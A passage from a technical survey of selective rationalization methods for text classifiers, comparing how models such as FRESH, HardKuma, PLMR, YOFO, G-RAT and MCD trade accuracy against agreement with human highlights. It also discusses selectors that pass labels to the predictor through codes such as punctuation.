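| Information bottleneck | Evidence Inference | BERT | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | −5.8 |

AskUbuntu scores are mean average precision, five-class SST scores are accuracy and the rest are F1, all in percent. The bottleneck model selects whole sentences. The closest equivalent for SPECTRA is the drop in F1 from 0.75 to 0.68 in the sentence-matching experiment.

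These results date from 2016 to 2022 and come from small networks, so they don't show how much accuracy a current language model would lose. The scores are comparable only within a row. On IMDb, FRESH scores higher with 2% of a review (87.9) than HardKuma's recurrent network does with all of it (87.4), probably because their encoders differ. The changes in score between full and selected text are somewhat easier to compare. At similar selection rates, FRESH loses less than HardKuma on IMDb but more on music reviews.

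The choice of words can matter far more than their number. F1 fell from 87.9 to 59.7 when FRESH used integrated gradients instead to pick its 2% of each IMDb review, with the same encoder and the same number of words.

An accuracy loss in the table can therefore have more than one cause, each with a different remedy. The selected words may contain too little evidence, which only a longer selection can fix. The selector may also be hard to train and settle on poor words when better ones of the same length exist. Some models are also trained to match human highlights, which can lead them to drop words that would have helped the classification.

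Paranjape and colleagues gave their model human highlights for a quarter of the training texts, in place of the bottleneck penalty. F1 rose from 84.7 to 88.8 on FEVER and from 62.1 to 66.4 on MultiRC, both within a point of the full-text score. If the model kept the same share of sentences as before, most of the original drop in F1 came from choosing the wrong sentences. Training the model to match human highlights raised accuracy here because it made the selector easier to train. On film reviews, the highlights raised F1 only from 84.0 to 85.4, still far below the full-text score of 91.0.

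### Why BERT did not simply improve these models

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports a case where BERT selected words less well than the recurrent networks of 2016, although it is a much better text classifier. The model of Lei and colleagues agreed with human highlights about smell with an F1 of 41.8 using a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 using a three-layer one, and 32.0 using BERT. The three newer methods for which the paper gives results with both types of network also scored 12 to 18 points lower with BERT than with a three-layer recurrent network.

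The paper attributes this to the similarity of BERT's token vectors. Each layer mixes information between tokens, so after many layers the vectors in a sentence have a lot in common. To measure this, the paper adds up the variance of each vector dimension across the tokens in a sentence. In BERT and two related models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, the total was much smaller at the last layer than at earlier ones. A selector that receives nearly the same vector for "the" and "amber" will give them nearly the same score. The predictor is powerful enough to get many labels right from badly chosen words, so training does little to correct the selector.

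The proposed method, PLMR, makes three changes:

- The first seven of BERT's twelve layers select the words and the other five predict the label, so the selector works with vectors that still differ.
- Two of the selecting layers remove tokens in stages, which stops irrelevant words from mixing further with the rest.
- During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, and a further term penalises the model when the selection gives a higher loss than the full text does.

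At a selection rate of 10%, PLMR had an F1 of 64.0 for smell, compared with 32.0 for the BERT version of the older model, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, at 85.5% compared with 84.0%. A selector can therefore be badly trained with little loss of accuracy. Conversely, replacing BERT with its larger version raised PLMR's accuracy for appearance from 86.3% to 92.1%, while F1 stayed at about 89.

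F1 also depends on the length of the selection. For appearance, PLMR had an F1 of 70.0 at a selection rate of 10%, 89.0 at 20% and 72.9 at 29%. Its precision and recall imply that the human highlights cover about 18% of the text, so even a perfect selection of 10% could reach an F1 of only about 72. Accuracy rose slightly across the three rates, from 85.6% to 87.5%. The paper reports no accuracy for a BERT that reads the whole review, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using only the selection.

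Similar vectors are probably not the whole explanation, because the effect of BERT also depends on the data and on how the selector and predictor are combined. In PLMR's beer reviews, the ratings for different aspects are correlated, which makes it easy to select remarks about the wrong aspect. On reviews with less correlated ratings, Jiang and colleagues found that the BERT version of the older model had a higher F1 than the recurrent version for appearance (82.8 against 72.3) and smell (73.9 against 58.1), and a slightly lower one for palate. But when the selector and the predictor shared one BERT, F1 for appearance fell to 25.6.

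### Dropping words layer by layer

Jiang and colleagues' own method, YOFO, uses a single BERT to both select tokens and predict the label in one pass. At each layer, a small network selects which of the remaining tokens to remove permanently. One special token always stays, and its final vector determines the label. The training loss includes the gap between the share of tokens left at each layer and a target for that layer.

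When YOFO kept 13% to 18% of the words, its F1 was 89.2 for appearance, 91.0 for smell and 79.2 for palate, 6 to 17 points higher than for the BERT version of the older model. Accuracy was 0.8 points lower for appearance, 4.0 points higher for smell and 1.1 points higher for palate.

However, these accuracies partly reflect the removed words, because the lower layers pass some of a token's information to other tokens before it is dropped. Jiang and colleagues accept this because they want a rationale to support the prediction rather than produce it. In their comparison of layers, when YOFO dropped tokens between layers 3 and 6, the best setting had an F1 of 81.1 and a validation accuracy of 88.0%. When it dropped them between layers 9 and 12, one setting matched the 90.1% accuracy of a BERT that keeps every token, but its F1 was only 42.2. Removing tokens late does not reduce accuracy because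 the model has already processed the whole text, and for the same reason the remaining words explain little. PLMR may share this problem, since its predictor consists of the upper layers of the network that made the selection.

Jiang and colleagues trained a new BERT on only the words YOFO selected for appearance. It scored 86.8% on the validation reviews, compared with 90.1% with full texts and 75.9% for always predicting the most common label. The selected words therefore preserved about three quarters of BERT's gain over that baseline. This is the clearest estimate here of how much accuracy is lost by using fewer words, although the selection itself may reveal something about the label, as it can with FRESH.

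### Selection on unfamiliar text

Irrelevant words that happen to predict the label in one collection may not do so in another, so a selective model might perform better on new kinds of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras tested this by running each of their models on two datasets it was not trained on, which gives 12 pairs per method.

On average, HardKuma lost 2.2 points compared with its full-text counterpart on unfamiliar data and 2.6 points on familiar data. FRESH lost 5.4 and 2.9 points, respectively. Most of FRESH's extra loss on unfamiliar data came from the models trained on Yelp's restaurant reviews, and without them its loss there was 2.7 points. When trained on Yelp and tested on film-review sentences, FRESH scored 59.3, compared with 86.8 for the full-text BERT. HardKuma also had its largest losses after training on Yelp. Selecting words therefore gave no general protection against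 a change of domain, but it usually didn't make the drop in score larger either.

Chrysostomou and Aletras give a more favourable account, reporting no significant difference from the full-text model in 9 of 12 pairs for HardKuma and 5 of 12 for FRESH. With five runs per model, this is weak evidence that the scores are equal. The full-text model can also be a weak baseline. After training on IMDb, the recurrent network scored 41.0 on Yelp and HardKuma scored 47.2, both poor results for a two-class task.

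The length of the selection can also change with the training data. HardKuma kept 57% of the words in film-review sentences when trained on them, but only 14% when trained on Yelp. The Yelp model picked about 11 words per text on both Yelp and IMDb, although IMDb reviews are longer. A selection rate set on one collection therefore needs to be measured again on the next.

The study also scored ordinary attribution methods on unfamiliar text. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were often better there than on familiar text, but the scores of random words improved as well. For a model trained on film-review sentences, the comprehensiveness of random words rose from 0.19 to 0.23 on full reviews. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend judging every method by how much it outscores random words. They also found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness rarely predict how well FRESH will do with the same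 attribution method, so the scores cannot replace training the second classifier.

### The price of agreeing with people

To isolate the pressure to match human highlights, one has to let the classifier keep the whole text. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, did this with a combined loss:

loss = w1 × classification loss + w2 × highlight loss

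where w1 and w2 add up to 1. The highlight loss falls when the classifier responds more strongly to the human highlight than to random words from the same text. There is no selector to train, and no words go missing. An optimisation program chose up to 30 pairs of weights, trained a model for each and so traced a curve of accuracy against plausibility. On such a curve, the interesting models are those that no other model beats on one measure without losing on the other. They form the Pareto frontier.

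For each combination of dataset and classifier, Resck and colleagues picked one model from the curve and compared it with a model trained the ordinary way. The table gives the change in accuracy, then the change in how well LIME's scores rank human-marked words above the rest, both in percentage points.

| Dataset | DistilBERT | BERT-Mini | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | −0.8 / +1.1 | −0.8 / +2.5 | −9.4 / +7.0 |
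| Movie Reviews | −0.3 / +0.5 | +0.3 / +0.4 | +0.6 / +0.9 |
| Tweets | +0.1 / +1.3 | +0.4 / +0.6 | +0.2 / +0.4 |

DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small versions of BERT, and the last column is a logistic regression on weighted word frequencies. Accuracy and plausibility both improved in five of the nine cases. The two losses conflict during training, but the highlights can help on test texts by drawing the classifier away from irrelevant words, much as dropping the 20 useless numbers did in the earlier example. By contrast, the logistic regression on hate speech gained the most plausibility but lost 9.4 points of accuracy, with 99.8% of the weight on the highlight loss.

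These figures probably make the results look somewhat better than they are, since Resck and colleagues picked the models by eye from the test results. For the BERT variants, they also retrained only the final layer on the combined loss, which limits how far the highlights could change the classifier. Still, a change of less than one point in eight of nine cases suggests that mild pressure to agree with people has little effect on accuracy. Most of the gains in plausibility are also small, at about a point or less.

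## When does a sparse selection mislead?

Suppose a select-then-predict model learns the punctuation code mentioned earlier. Its selector keeps one comma from each film review it classifies as positive and one full stop from each of the others. The predictor receives only that mark. Its labels are as accurate as the selector's classifications, but the highlighted mark doesn't explain any of the labels.

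The basic training objective does not rule this out. It rewards correct labels and penalizes selected words and switches, and the punctuation code does well on all three. With the beer-review penalties of 0.0003 per word and 0.0006 per switch, selecting a full stop in the middle of a text incurs a penalty of 0.0015, while selecting "awful acting" incurs 0.0018.

### Signs of a code in trained models

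Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call such highlights Trojan explanations. A selector could signal the label through the position of the highlight or the number of capital letters in it, as well as through punctuation. It could also keep strong words only for positive reviews, so that the predictor outputs "negative" whenever the highlight contains none.

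To look for traces of such messages, they trained a separate network to predict a model's decisions from the mask alone. The mask showed which positions the selector had kept, but not which words stood there. The table gives the percentage of decisions the network predicted correctly.

| Model | SST (two classes) | AgNews | IMDb | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
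| Lei and colleagues | 59.7 | 41.4 | 69.1 | 33.5 |
| HardKuma | 62.8 | 42.4 | – | – |
| FRESH | 52.2 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 38.9 |

The masks usually contain some information about the decision, and on IMDb the oldest model's masks contain a lot. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors use the mask. The pattern can also arise without the selector encoding the decision. If unhappy reviewers write longer complaints, a selector that only picks out evidence will keep longer passages from negative reviews.

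A second test predicted the decisions using only text length and counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On IMDb, these features predicted 51.2% of the decisions when taken from the full reviews and 57.8% when taken from the words that Lei and colleagues' model selected. Selection made these superficial features slightly more informative. A weak code would be expected to have this effect, but the result again does not prove that one exists.

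A selector can also encode the answer in words that look like a plausible explanation. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) first describes a selector that relies on an ordinary classifier, which reads the full text. The selector keeps the first word if this classifier predicts "positive" and the first two words if it predicts "negative", and a second classifier learns to infer the answer from the number of words. The paper then changes the selector so that it keeps the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the first classifier's prediction. As can happen with FRESH, the reader of a mixed review now sees only the praise or only the complaints. The highlight is convincing, but the decision still comes from the first classifier, which nobody can inspect. One could train a single network to imitate that classifier and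 the selector together, and the result would look like any other select-then-predict model.

### The dispute over faithfulness by construction

Defenders of the design cite what they call certification of exclusion, a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. Liu, Wang and colleagues write in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) that this guarantee maintains faithfulness, so researchers can concentrate on plausibility.

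The guarantee covers the predictor but not the whole model. In the punctuation example, changing "awful" to "wonderful" would make the selector keep a comma instead of a full stop, which would change the label even though neither word was in the highlight.

A sensible highlight can mislead in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and adds that the writer was "only disappointed that it's so short". The model wrongly labels it negative and highlights "disappointed". This could happen if the selector learned to imitate human highlights from training data in which "Iran" goes with negative labels even more often than "disappointed" does. People tend not to highlight a country's name as their reason, so the selector makes its decision from "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the classifier. The model would label the review positive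 if the film were about Hawaii, but a reader would take the error for an innocent overreaction to one word. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector, and it is one reason they regard the pursuit of plausible highlights as an ethical issue.

The phrase "faithful by construction" is therefore accurate only about what the predictor saw, but most people who look at a highlight want to know why the whole model predicted the label.

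The critics disagree about the remedy. In Jacovi and Goldberg's predict-select-verify scheme, the predictor first classifies the full text, the selector then picks words that support this decision, and the predictor must give the same label for those words alone. The selector can't pass the predictor a label through its choice of words, because the label already exists, and accuracy doesn't suffer. Zheng and colleagues want the selection to come first, with a selector that gathers the relevant evidence for every label and leaves the decision to the predictor. They add that people must be able to understand this selector. The predictor is already a black box, so if the selector is one too, no part of the model is interpretable.

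Both proposals have serious gaps. Zheng and colleagues object that predict-select-verify runs the predictor on fragments, to which it may respond arbitrarily. Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by also training the predictor on randomly highlighted texts, but their check still tests only sufficiency. The single word "did", to which Feng and colleagues reduced a question, would pass because the model's answer stayed the same. Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many selections can pass, and look for ones that explain why the model preferred its label to a particular alternative.

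The other proposal needs a selector that people understand, and nobody knows how to build one. Zheng and colleagues tested two existing selectors, HardKuma and the score-function model, on film-review sentences. They replaced single words with synonyms, such as "writer" with "author", and considered only replacements that left the prediction unchanged. The selection still changed in 33.5% of cases for HardKuma and 22.6% for the score-function model. With HardKuma, more than 70% of the changes affected a word other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

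They also showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten examples of a selector's choices, then asked them to match selections to sentences before and after a replacement. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing. These results show that knowing the selected words gives people little idea of how the selector chose them, but they don't show that either selector was sending a code.

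### A third model for the unselected words

If the selector sends a full stop and leaves "awful acting" behind, the evidence is still there in the unselected words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this to discourage codes, which it calls degeneration. Yu and colleagues add a complement predictor, which learns to predict the label from those words, and charge the selector the comprehensiveness penalty that Chalkidis and colleagues later tried on court cases:

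penalty = max(L(selection) − L(unselected words) + h, 0)

where L is the prediction loss and h is the margin. Suppose the loss from the selection is 0.2 and the margin is 0.3. If the selector kept "awful acting", the loss from the other words might be 0.6, and the penalty is 0. If it kept only a full stop, the complement predictor can read "awful acting". Its loss might then be 0.2 as well, and the penalty is 0.3.

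Yu and colleagues also built an introspective selector, which first classifies the full text and then uses that label to choose the words. Knowing the label should help the selector find the evidence, but it also makes a code very easy to learn, so this selector is a good test of the third model. They used beer reviews labelled as positive or negative about appearance. In one task, the models read the whole review and selected 10% of it. In the other, they read only the sentences about appearance and selected about eight words.

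| Selector | Whole review: accuracy | Whole review: precision against human highlights | Appearance sentences: accuracy from selected words | Appearance sentences: accuracy from unselected words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7 | 17.8 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same with a third model | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
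| Introspective with a third model | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

All values are percentages. A classifier that reads everything is right 87.6% of the time in the first task and 87.1% in the second.

The introspective selector on its own nearly matches these full-text accuracies, but in the second task it must have left most of the evidence behind. The words it leaves out are almost as informative as the words it keeps, and more informative than what remains after random selection. From a review that compared a beer to swamp water, it kept ". looks", "no" and "no". With the third model, it kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". Adding that model lowered accuracy by only one or two points and raised precision by 17.

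The third model helps the older selector much less, perhaps because that selector relied less on a code in the first place. It still raised recall on whole reviews from 80.0% to 85.2% when the models selected 20% of the words. Every version also leaves a lot of evidence unselected. A classifier can predict the right label from the unselected words more than 73% of the time, compared with 51.3% without any words. People who saw only the unselected words guessed the sentiment correctly for 63.5% of the texts with Lei and colleagues' selector and 58.0% with the full new model.

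Yu and colleagues prove that a selection that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact achieves the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't exclude codes, because a selection can have all three properties and still contain a code. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the selector can keep all the relevant words and add its code. The complement predictor then has nothing useful to predict from, so the penalty is zero, but the main predictor may still use the code instead of the relevant words. A third model can check what the highlight contains, but not which part of it the predictor uses. The relevant words even make the highlight more convincing.

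### How selector and predictor lock each other in

A model can also select poor words without using a code. Liu and colleagues give a simplified example of beer reviews in which good brands tend to both smell and taste good, while the smell label depends only on the remarks about smell. Those remarks give the right smell label 90% of the time. The remarks about taste also give it 75.6% of the time, but only because taste and smell both depend on the brand.

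Suppose the selector happens to start with the remarks about taste. The predictor learns from them and reaches an average loss of 0.56, but it learns nothing about words for smell. If the selector then selects a remark about smell, the predictor can only give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The selector therefore returns to the taste remarks, and the predictor never learns about smell. The loss would fall to 0.33 if both switched to smell, but neither can lower it by switching alone.

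The same process can produce a code from data that contain no such pattern. Suppose every review has both a comma and a full stop, so neither helps predict the label. An untrained selector happens to keep the comma for 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones, and the full stop for the rest. When the predictor receives a comma, the review now has a 55% chance of being positive. The predictor can learn this, and training can then push the selector to strengthen the pattern. Cleaning the dataset would not help, because the correlation arises only through selection. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* also warns of spurious correlations in clean datasets.

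One solution is to train part of the model on words that the selector doesn't currently prefer. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) does this with a method called A2R. Its selector gives each word an attention weight. One predictor receives the whole text, with each word weighted by its attention. The other receives only words selected at random, using the weights as probabilities.

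Suppose the words about smell have a weight of 0.1 and those about taste 0.9. The first predictor gets a weak signal from the smell words in every review, so it can learn to use them. Raising their weight then improves its predictions. Because both predictors share the weights, the higher weight also makes the mask more likely to include those words.

Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, use a separate guide instead, in a method called G-RAT. The guide is an ordinary classifier with attention that reads the full text. It helps in two ways:

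- Its attention weights tell the selector which words to keep. G-RAT divides each weight by the average weight and caps the result at 1, so weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 become targets of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4. Random noise in the guide's attention makes it harder for the selector to preserve a precise code.
- Its predictions are a target for the predictor, which incurs a penalty if its output for the selected words differs from the guide's output for the full text.

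The combined penalty is

τ × λ1 × (gap between selector and guide) + (1 − τ) × λ2 × (gap between predictor and guide)

where λ1 is 5 and λ2 is 1. During training, τ falls from 1 to 0, so the guide first influences the selection and later the prediction. After training, Hu and Yu discard the guide.

To test G-RAT, researchers sabotaged the selector before joint training by teaching it to use the first word of the review to signal the label, until the signal was correct for a chosen share of texts. They then trained the whole model as usual and compared the selected words with human highlights. The table shows the F1 scores for this comparison. FR is a 2022 method in which the selector and the predictor share an encoder.

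| Aspect | Accuracy of the planted signal | Model of Lei and colleagues | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 55% | 61.6 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| Smell | 65% | 45.9 | 42.8 | 73.6 |
| Smell | 75% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 58.5 |
| Smell | 80% | 2.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Palate | 55% | 0.2 | 26.5 | 62.1 |
| Palate | 70% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50.4 |
| Palate | 75% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

G-RAT recovers from much stronger signals than the other two, but it also fails when the signal is strong enough. Its label accuracy does not show this failure. With the 80% signal on palate, it predicted 86.9% of the labels correctly, but its F1 was 0.2.

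The planted signals are artificial, and the gains are smaller on ordinary beer reviews. G-RAT had an F1 of 84.0 for appearance, 76.6 for smell and 65.2 for palate on these reviews, compared with 72.3, 58.1 and 65.5 for the model of Lei and colleagues. A2R scored 72.5, 63.2 and 57.4, so access to the full text does not guarantee better highlights. Most of G-RAT's advantage disappears against FR, which scored 82.8, 73.4 and 67.0.

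### Why the objective rewards words that merely correlate

Most select-then-predict models are trained to select the words that have the most mutual information with the label. Mutual information measures how well words predict the label, whatever the reason. In the simplified beer world, remarks about smell have 0.37 nats of mutual information with the smell label, remarks about taste have 0.14, and neutral words, such as the size of the bottle, have none. A selector that has found only neutral words therefore increases mutual information by switching to remarks about taste, and it may then keep selecting those instead of remarks about smell.

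Without a length penalty, selecting the smell description would still be better than selecting the taste description, but a penalty can reverse the order. Suppose that the penalty is 0.03 per selected word, and that a review describes the smell in ten words and the taste in one, "delicious". The total to minimize is then 0.33 + 0.30 = 0.63 for the smell description and 0.56 + 0.03 = 0.59 for "delicious".

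### Invariance across environments

Invariant rationalisation, or INVRAT, a method that Chang and colleagues proposed in 2020, tries to remove such correlations by comparing several groups of texts, called environments. The selected words should predict the label equally well in each of them:

P(label | selection, environment) = P(label | selection)

Suppose that in a second environment the taste follows the quality of the brand 60% of the time instead of 90%. Remarks about smell still give the right smell label 90% of the time, but remarks about taste give it only 56% of the time, so only smell satisfies the condition.

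This works only if the correlation differs between environments. If taste had the same 75.6% accuracy in both, it would pass the test. Liu and colleagues therefore object that dividing the texts usefully requires knowing in advance which features are misleading, and that the method can't deal with correlations nobody has thought of.

### The D-separation criterion

Liu and colleagues look for a criterion that needs no environments. They represent the data as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. Taste is connected to the smell label by the path

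taste ← brand → smell → label

Once the remarks about smell are known, the remarks about taste add no information about the label. In graphical models, smell "blocks" the path between taste and the label. A selection d-separates the unselected words from the label if it blocks every path between them. Liu and colleagues prove that a selection does this exactly when it includes all the direct causes of the label, provided the label doesn't influence the text.

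They turn this into a training method called MCD, for minimum conditional dependence. If the unselected words add nothing, the selection must give the same label probabilities as the full text. The selector therefore minimises

KL( P(label | full text), P(label | selection) ) + length and continuity penalties

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A single predictor learns to classify both full texts and selections, and supplies both probabilities.

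The criterion is less new than it looks. If the probabilities were exact, the average divergence would equal

H(label | selection) − H(label | full text)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the label. The selector cannot change the second term, and minimising the first is the same as maximising mutual information. In the beer example, the divergence is 0 for smell and 0.56 − 0.33 = 0.23 for taste, which is also the difference between their mutual information with the label. Nor does the criterion exclude a code. If the predictor reads the comma correctly, the comma gives the same probabilities as the full text and the divergence is zero. Yu and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that a degenerate selection can meet this condition, which they called sufficiency.

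Any advantage of MCD must therefore come from how it trains the model. Its predictor learns from full texts as well as selections, so MCD should make lock-in less likely, much as A2R and G-RAT do. This is consistent with the F1 scores in the table, which are for beer reviews with correlated ratings at a selection rate of about 20%.

| Method | Main target | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
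| Lei and colleagues | – | 42.0 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| INVRAT | Correlated features | 62.8 | 37.5 | 33.5 |
| Inter-RAT | Correlated features | 68.6 | 52.8 | 36.4 |
| FR | Codes | 79.6 | 65.2 | 45.3 |
| MCD | Both | 82.3 | 72.8 | 50.5 |

Inter-RAT is designed to adjust for hidden common causes such as the brand. FR does better than both INVRAT and Inter-RAT even though it doesn't correct for correlated features, so poor coordination between selector and predictor may account for much of the problem even here. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Liu and colleagues ran FR and MCD themselves but copied the first three rows from an earlier study.

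MCD also resisted a planted signal. On palate, with a signal that was right about 75% of the time, its F1 was 63.1, compared with 51.0 for FR and 8.8 for Lei and colleagues' model. This test was easier than Hu and Yu's, which kept the length and continuity penalties while planting the signal.

With BERT, MCD scored 87.1 for appearance, while the model of Lei and colleagues scored 14.7. The real difference is probably smaller, because Jiang and colleagues got far better results from a BERT version of that older model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that results with pretrained language models are very sensitive to the settings.

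### Learning shortcuts from the model's mistakes

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Explanations*, use human highlights to find misleading words. They train a select-then-predict model without highlights, leaving it free to learn any correlation, and then apply it to the quarter of the training texts that have them. Any run of three or more words that the model selected but people did not highlight counts as a shortcut. In one negative film review, the model selected a remark that the film "received a lukewarm response" on review sites. The remark predicts the label well, but it reports other people's opinions instead of giving a reason for the reviewer's own.

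A new model then learns that shortcuts say nothing about the label. Its loss includes

KL( equal probabilities for all labels, P(label | shortcut) )

This term is 0.51 if the predictor gives the shortcut a 90% probability of "negative", and 0 if it gives both labels 50%. A second version learns to imitate the network's representation of a shortcut, so it can apply the same idea to texts without human highlights.

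The method, called SSR, modestly improved on a baseline that used the same share of human highlights but no shortcuts. On film reviews, the F1 of the selected words rose from 30.4 to 33.2 with the first version of SSR and 34.6 with the second. On BoolQ, it rose from 43.0 to 47.6 and 43.8, respectively. Most of the benefit on BoolQ comes from the human highlights, since MCD, which uses none, scored only 23.1.

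The highlights also seem to help on unfamiliar text. After training on film reviews, the baseline with highlights had an F1 of 75.9 in labelling film-review sentences, compared with 45.3 for the model without highlights.

SSR's weak point is its definition of a shortcut. The original annotators of the film reviews left much of the evidence unmarked, so when a model selects a good phrase they overlooked, SSR classes the phrase as a shortcut and trains the predictor to ignore it.

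### Measuring which words the network responds to

Mutual information has another drawback, which Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, call diminishing returns. If a selection already contains "the food is very delicious", adding "and I like it very much" hardly changes the prediction, so the selector gets only a weak training signal to include the second phrase. They tested this on a trained predictor by replacing some of the words humans had highlighted with random words from the same text. Once more than about 60% of the input words were highlighted ones, adding more of them improved accuracy and loss much less.

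Their method, N2R, rewards the selector for words that produce a strong response inside the predictor. The predictor's encoder turns the selected words into a vector, and the selector minimises

−log(length of the vector)

The reasoning is that a trained network responds mainly to the kinds of input it has learned to use. For example, suppose a layer keeps the first of two numbers and sets the second to zero. It turns the input (3, 0) into a vector of length 3, but it turns (0, 3), which it doesn't use, into a vector of length 0. In the replacement experiment, the vector's length grew faster as the share of genuine words increased, in the same range where the usual objective became less effective.

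The table gives F1 against human highlights at a selection rate of about 15%. A2I uses adversarial attacks to find spurious correlations.

| Selector's objective | Beer appearance | Beer smell | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| Correct label, with A2I | 67.1 | 67.6 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| Vector length (N2R) | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
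| Both | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

N2R's lead over A2I ranges from about one point to more than five. The paper reports a relative gain of 5.1% for hotel service, but that figure uses the combined version's score of 49.5. With N2R's own score of 48.6, the gain is 3.2%.

A long vector shows that the encoder responds to the selected words, but not which label they support or whether the response depends on their meaning. If the predictor has learned to treat a comma as a sign of "positive", a comma may also produce a long vector. Used alone, N2R removes the selector's direct reward for passing on the label, which is the main incentive for a code to develop. The combined version restores that reward. Its higher agreement with human highlights cannot show whether the predictor relies on the highlighted words or on some other signal among them.

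## Do external knowledge bases make highlighted words more coherent?

The length and continuity penalties of Lei and colleagues depend only on the mask, not on whether the selected words are related. In the sentence "She knows that smoke causes addiction and headache", selecting "smoke" and "addiction" gives a penalty of 2λ1 + 4λ2, for two words and four switches in the mask. Selecting "knows" and "causes" gives the same penalty. Selecting "that smoke" gives only 2λ1 + 2λ2 because the two words are adjacent. Raising λ2 therefore strengthens the preference for phrases, but the penalties for the first two pairs remain equal.

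A knowledge base can supply the missing information. An ontology of drug abuse, for example, can record that abuse leads to side effects and that addiction is one of them. Researchers have used such knowledge to explain existing classifiers and to train new ones. The explanations often read better as a result, but there is hardly any direct evidence that the highlighted words themselves become more coherent. A direct test would compare highlights of the same length, made by the same method with and without the knowledge base. The main experiments so far also change several other things.

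### Linking words through an ontology

Lai, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *Ontology-based Interpretable Machine Learning for Textual Data*, use an ontology to change which words LIME deletes together when it explains an existing classifier. Their method, OnML, first links pairs of related words. Two words form a pair if they meet three conditions:

- They belong to concepts that the ontology connects directly.
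- They are in the same sentence.
- They are close together, with a limit of 3 for tweets and 10 for longer texts.

Lai and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences. In the first, a woman "uses orange juice" and doesn't like weed, and the second is the one about smoke, addiction and headache. The ontology contains five of their words: "use" and "smoke" as abuse behaviours, "weed" as a drug, "addiction" as a side effect and "headache" as a symptom. OnML finds two pairs, (smoke, addiction) and (smoke, headache). It doesn't link "addiction" to "headache" because the ontology has no direct connection between side effects and symptoms, and it doesn't link "weed" to "smoke" because they are in different sentences. The limit of 3 must count the words in between, since "smoke" and "headache" are four positions apart.

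The distance limit also stops OnML from linking "use" with "weed", which would be wrong because the woman uses orange juice. But the limit depends only on distance, so OnML could link the two words in "she does not use weed", where they are adjacent, despite the negation.

When OnML creates shortened texts for LIME, it keeps or deletes both words of a pair together. This can help when one word's effect depends on the other. In the toy classifier with the output 2g − 3gn, linking "not" and "good" would leave only two versions of "not good": the full text, with an output of −1, and the empty text, with an output of 0. The pair would then correctly get a score of −1, with no need to decide whether "good" counted for or against the label.

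Linking can also give credit to a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a text contains "smoke" and 0 if it doesn't. Ordinary LIME can find that deleting "addiction" has no effect. But if OnML always deletes "smoke" and "addiction" together, the output falls from 1 to 0 each time, and the fit cannot show which word was responsible. The explanation then highlights both words, which make a sensible pair even though the classifier ignored "addiction".

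### From linked pairs to readable phrases

OnML adds two other kinds of text to the pairs. For long documents, it looks for a word from a short list ("not", "no", "illegal", "against" and "without") and extends it one word at a time towards the end of the sentence. It keeps the most important extension, such as "not get any help". It also runs OLLIE, a program that extracts subject-predicate-object triples from sentences without using the classifier.

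The importance of a group of words is

importance = average LIME coefficient of the words × (f(full text) − f(text without the words))

where f is the classifier's score for the predicted label. Because of the multiplication, evidence against the label can look like evidence for it. If the average coefficient is −0.2 and deleting the words raises the score by 0.3, the importance is (−0.2) × (−0.3) = 0.06, the same as for words with a coefficient of 0.2 whose deletion lowers the score by 0.3.

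Finally, OnML merges everything it found in a sentence into one explanation. One complaint to a lender contains the words "a letter in saying loss mitigation application denied for not sending information to us". The ontology provides the pair (loss, application), the phrase search provides "not sending information", and OLLIE provides the triple "a letter; denied; mitigation application". The merged explanation is the whole quoted passage except "to us". It covers 12 of the sentence's 17 words, including "in", "saying" and "for", which were in none of the three parts.

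### What the OnML experiments compared

Lai and colleagues tested OnML on two classifiers. A linear classifier labelled 9,700 tweets as being about drug abuse or not, with 83.6% accuracy, and a recurrent network sorted 13,965 mortgage complaints into 16 categories, with 53% accuracy. They built an ontology for each task, with 506 terms and 18 relations for drug abuse and 572 terms and 9 relations for complaints. Much of this knowledge wasn't external to the data, because an algorithm grouped terms from the datasets themselves and people then removed unsuitable concepts.

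For the first test, they deleted the words in each method's explanation from 300 tweets about drug abuse and ran the classifier again. LIME's explanation could contain as many words as OnML's.

| Source of the deleted words | Fall in accuracy (points) | Change in score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15.0 | 27.0 |
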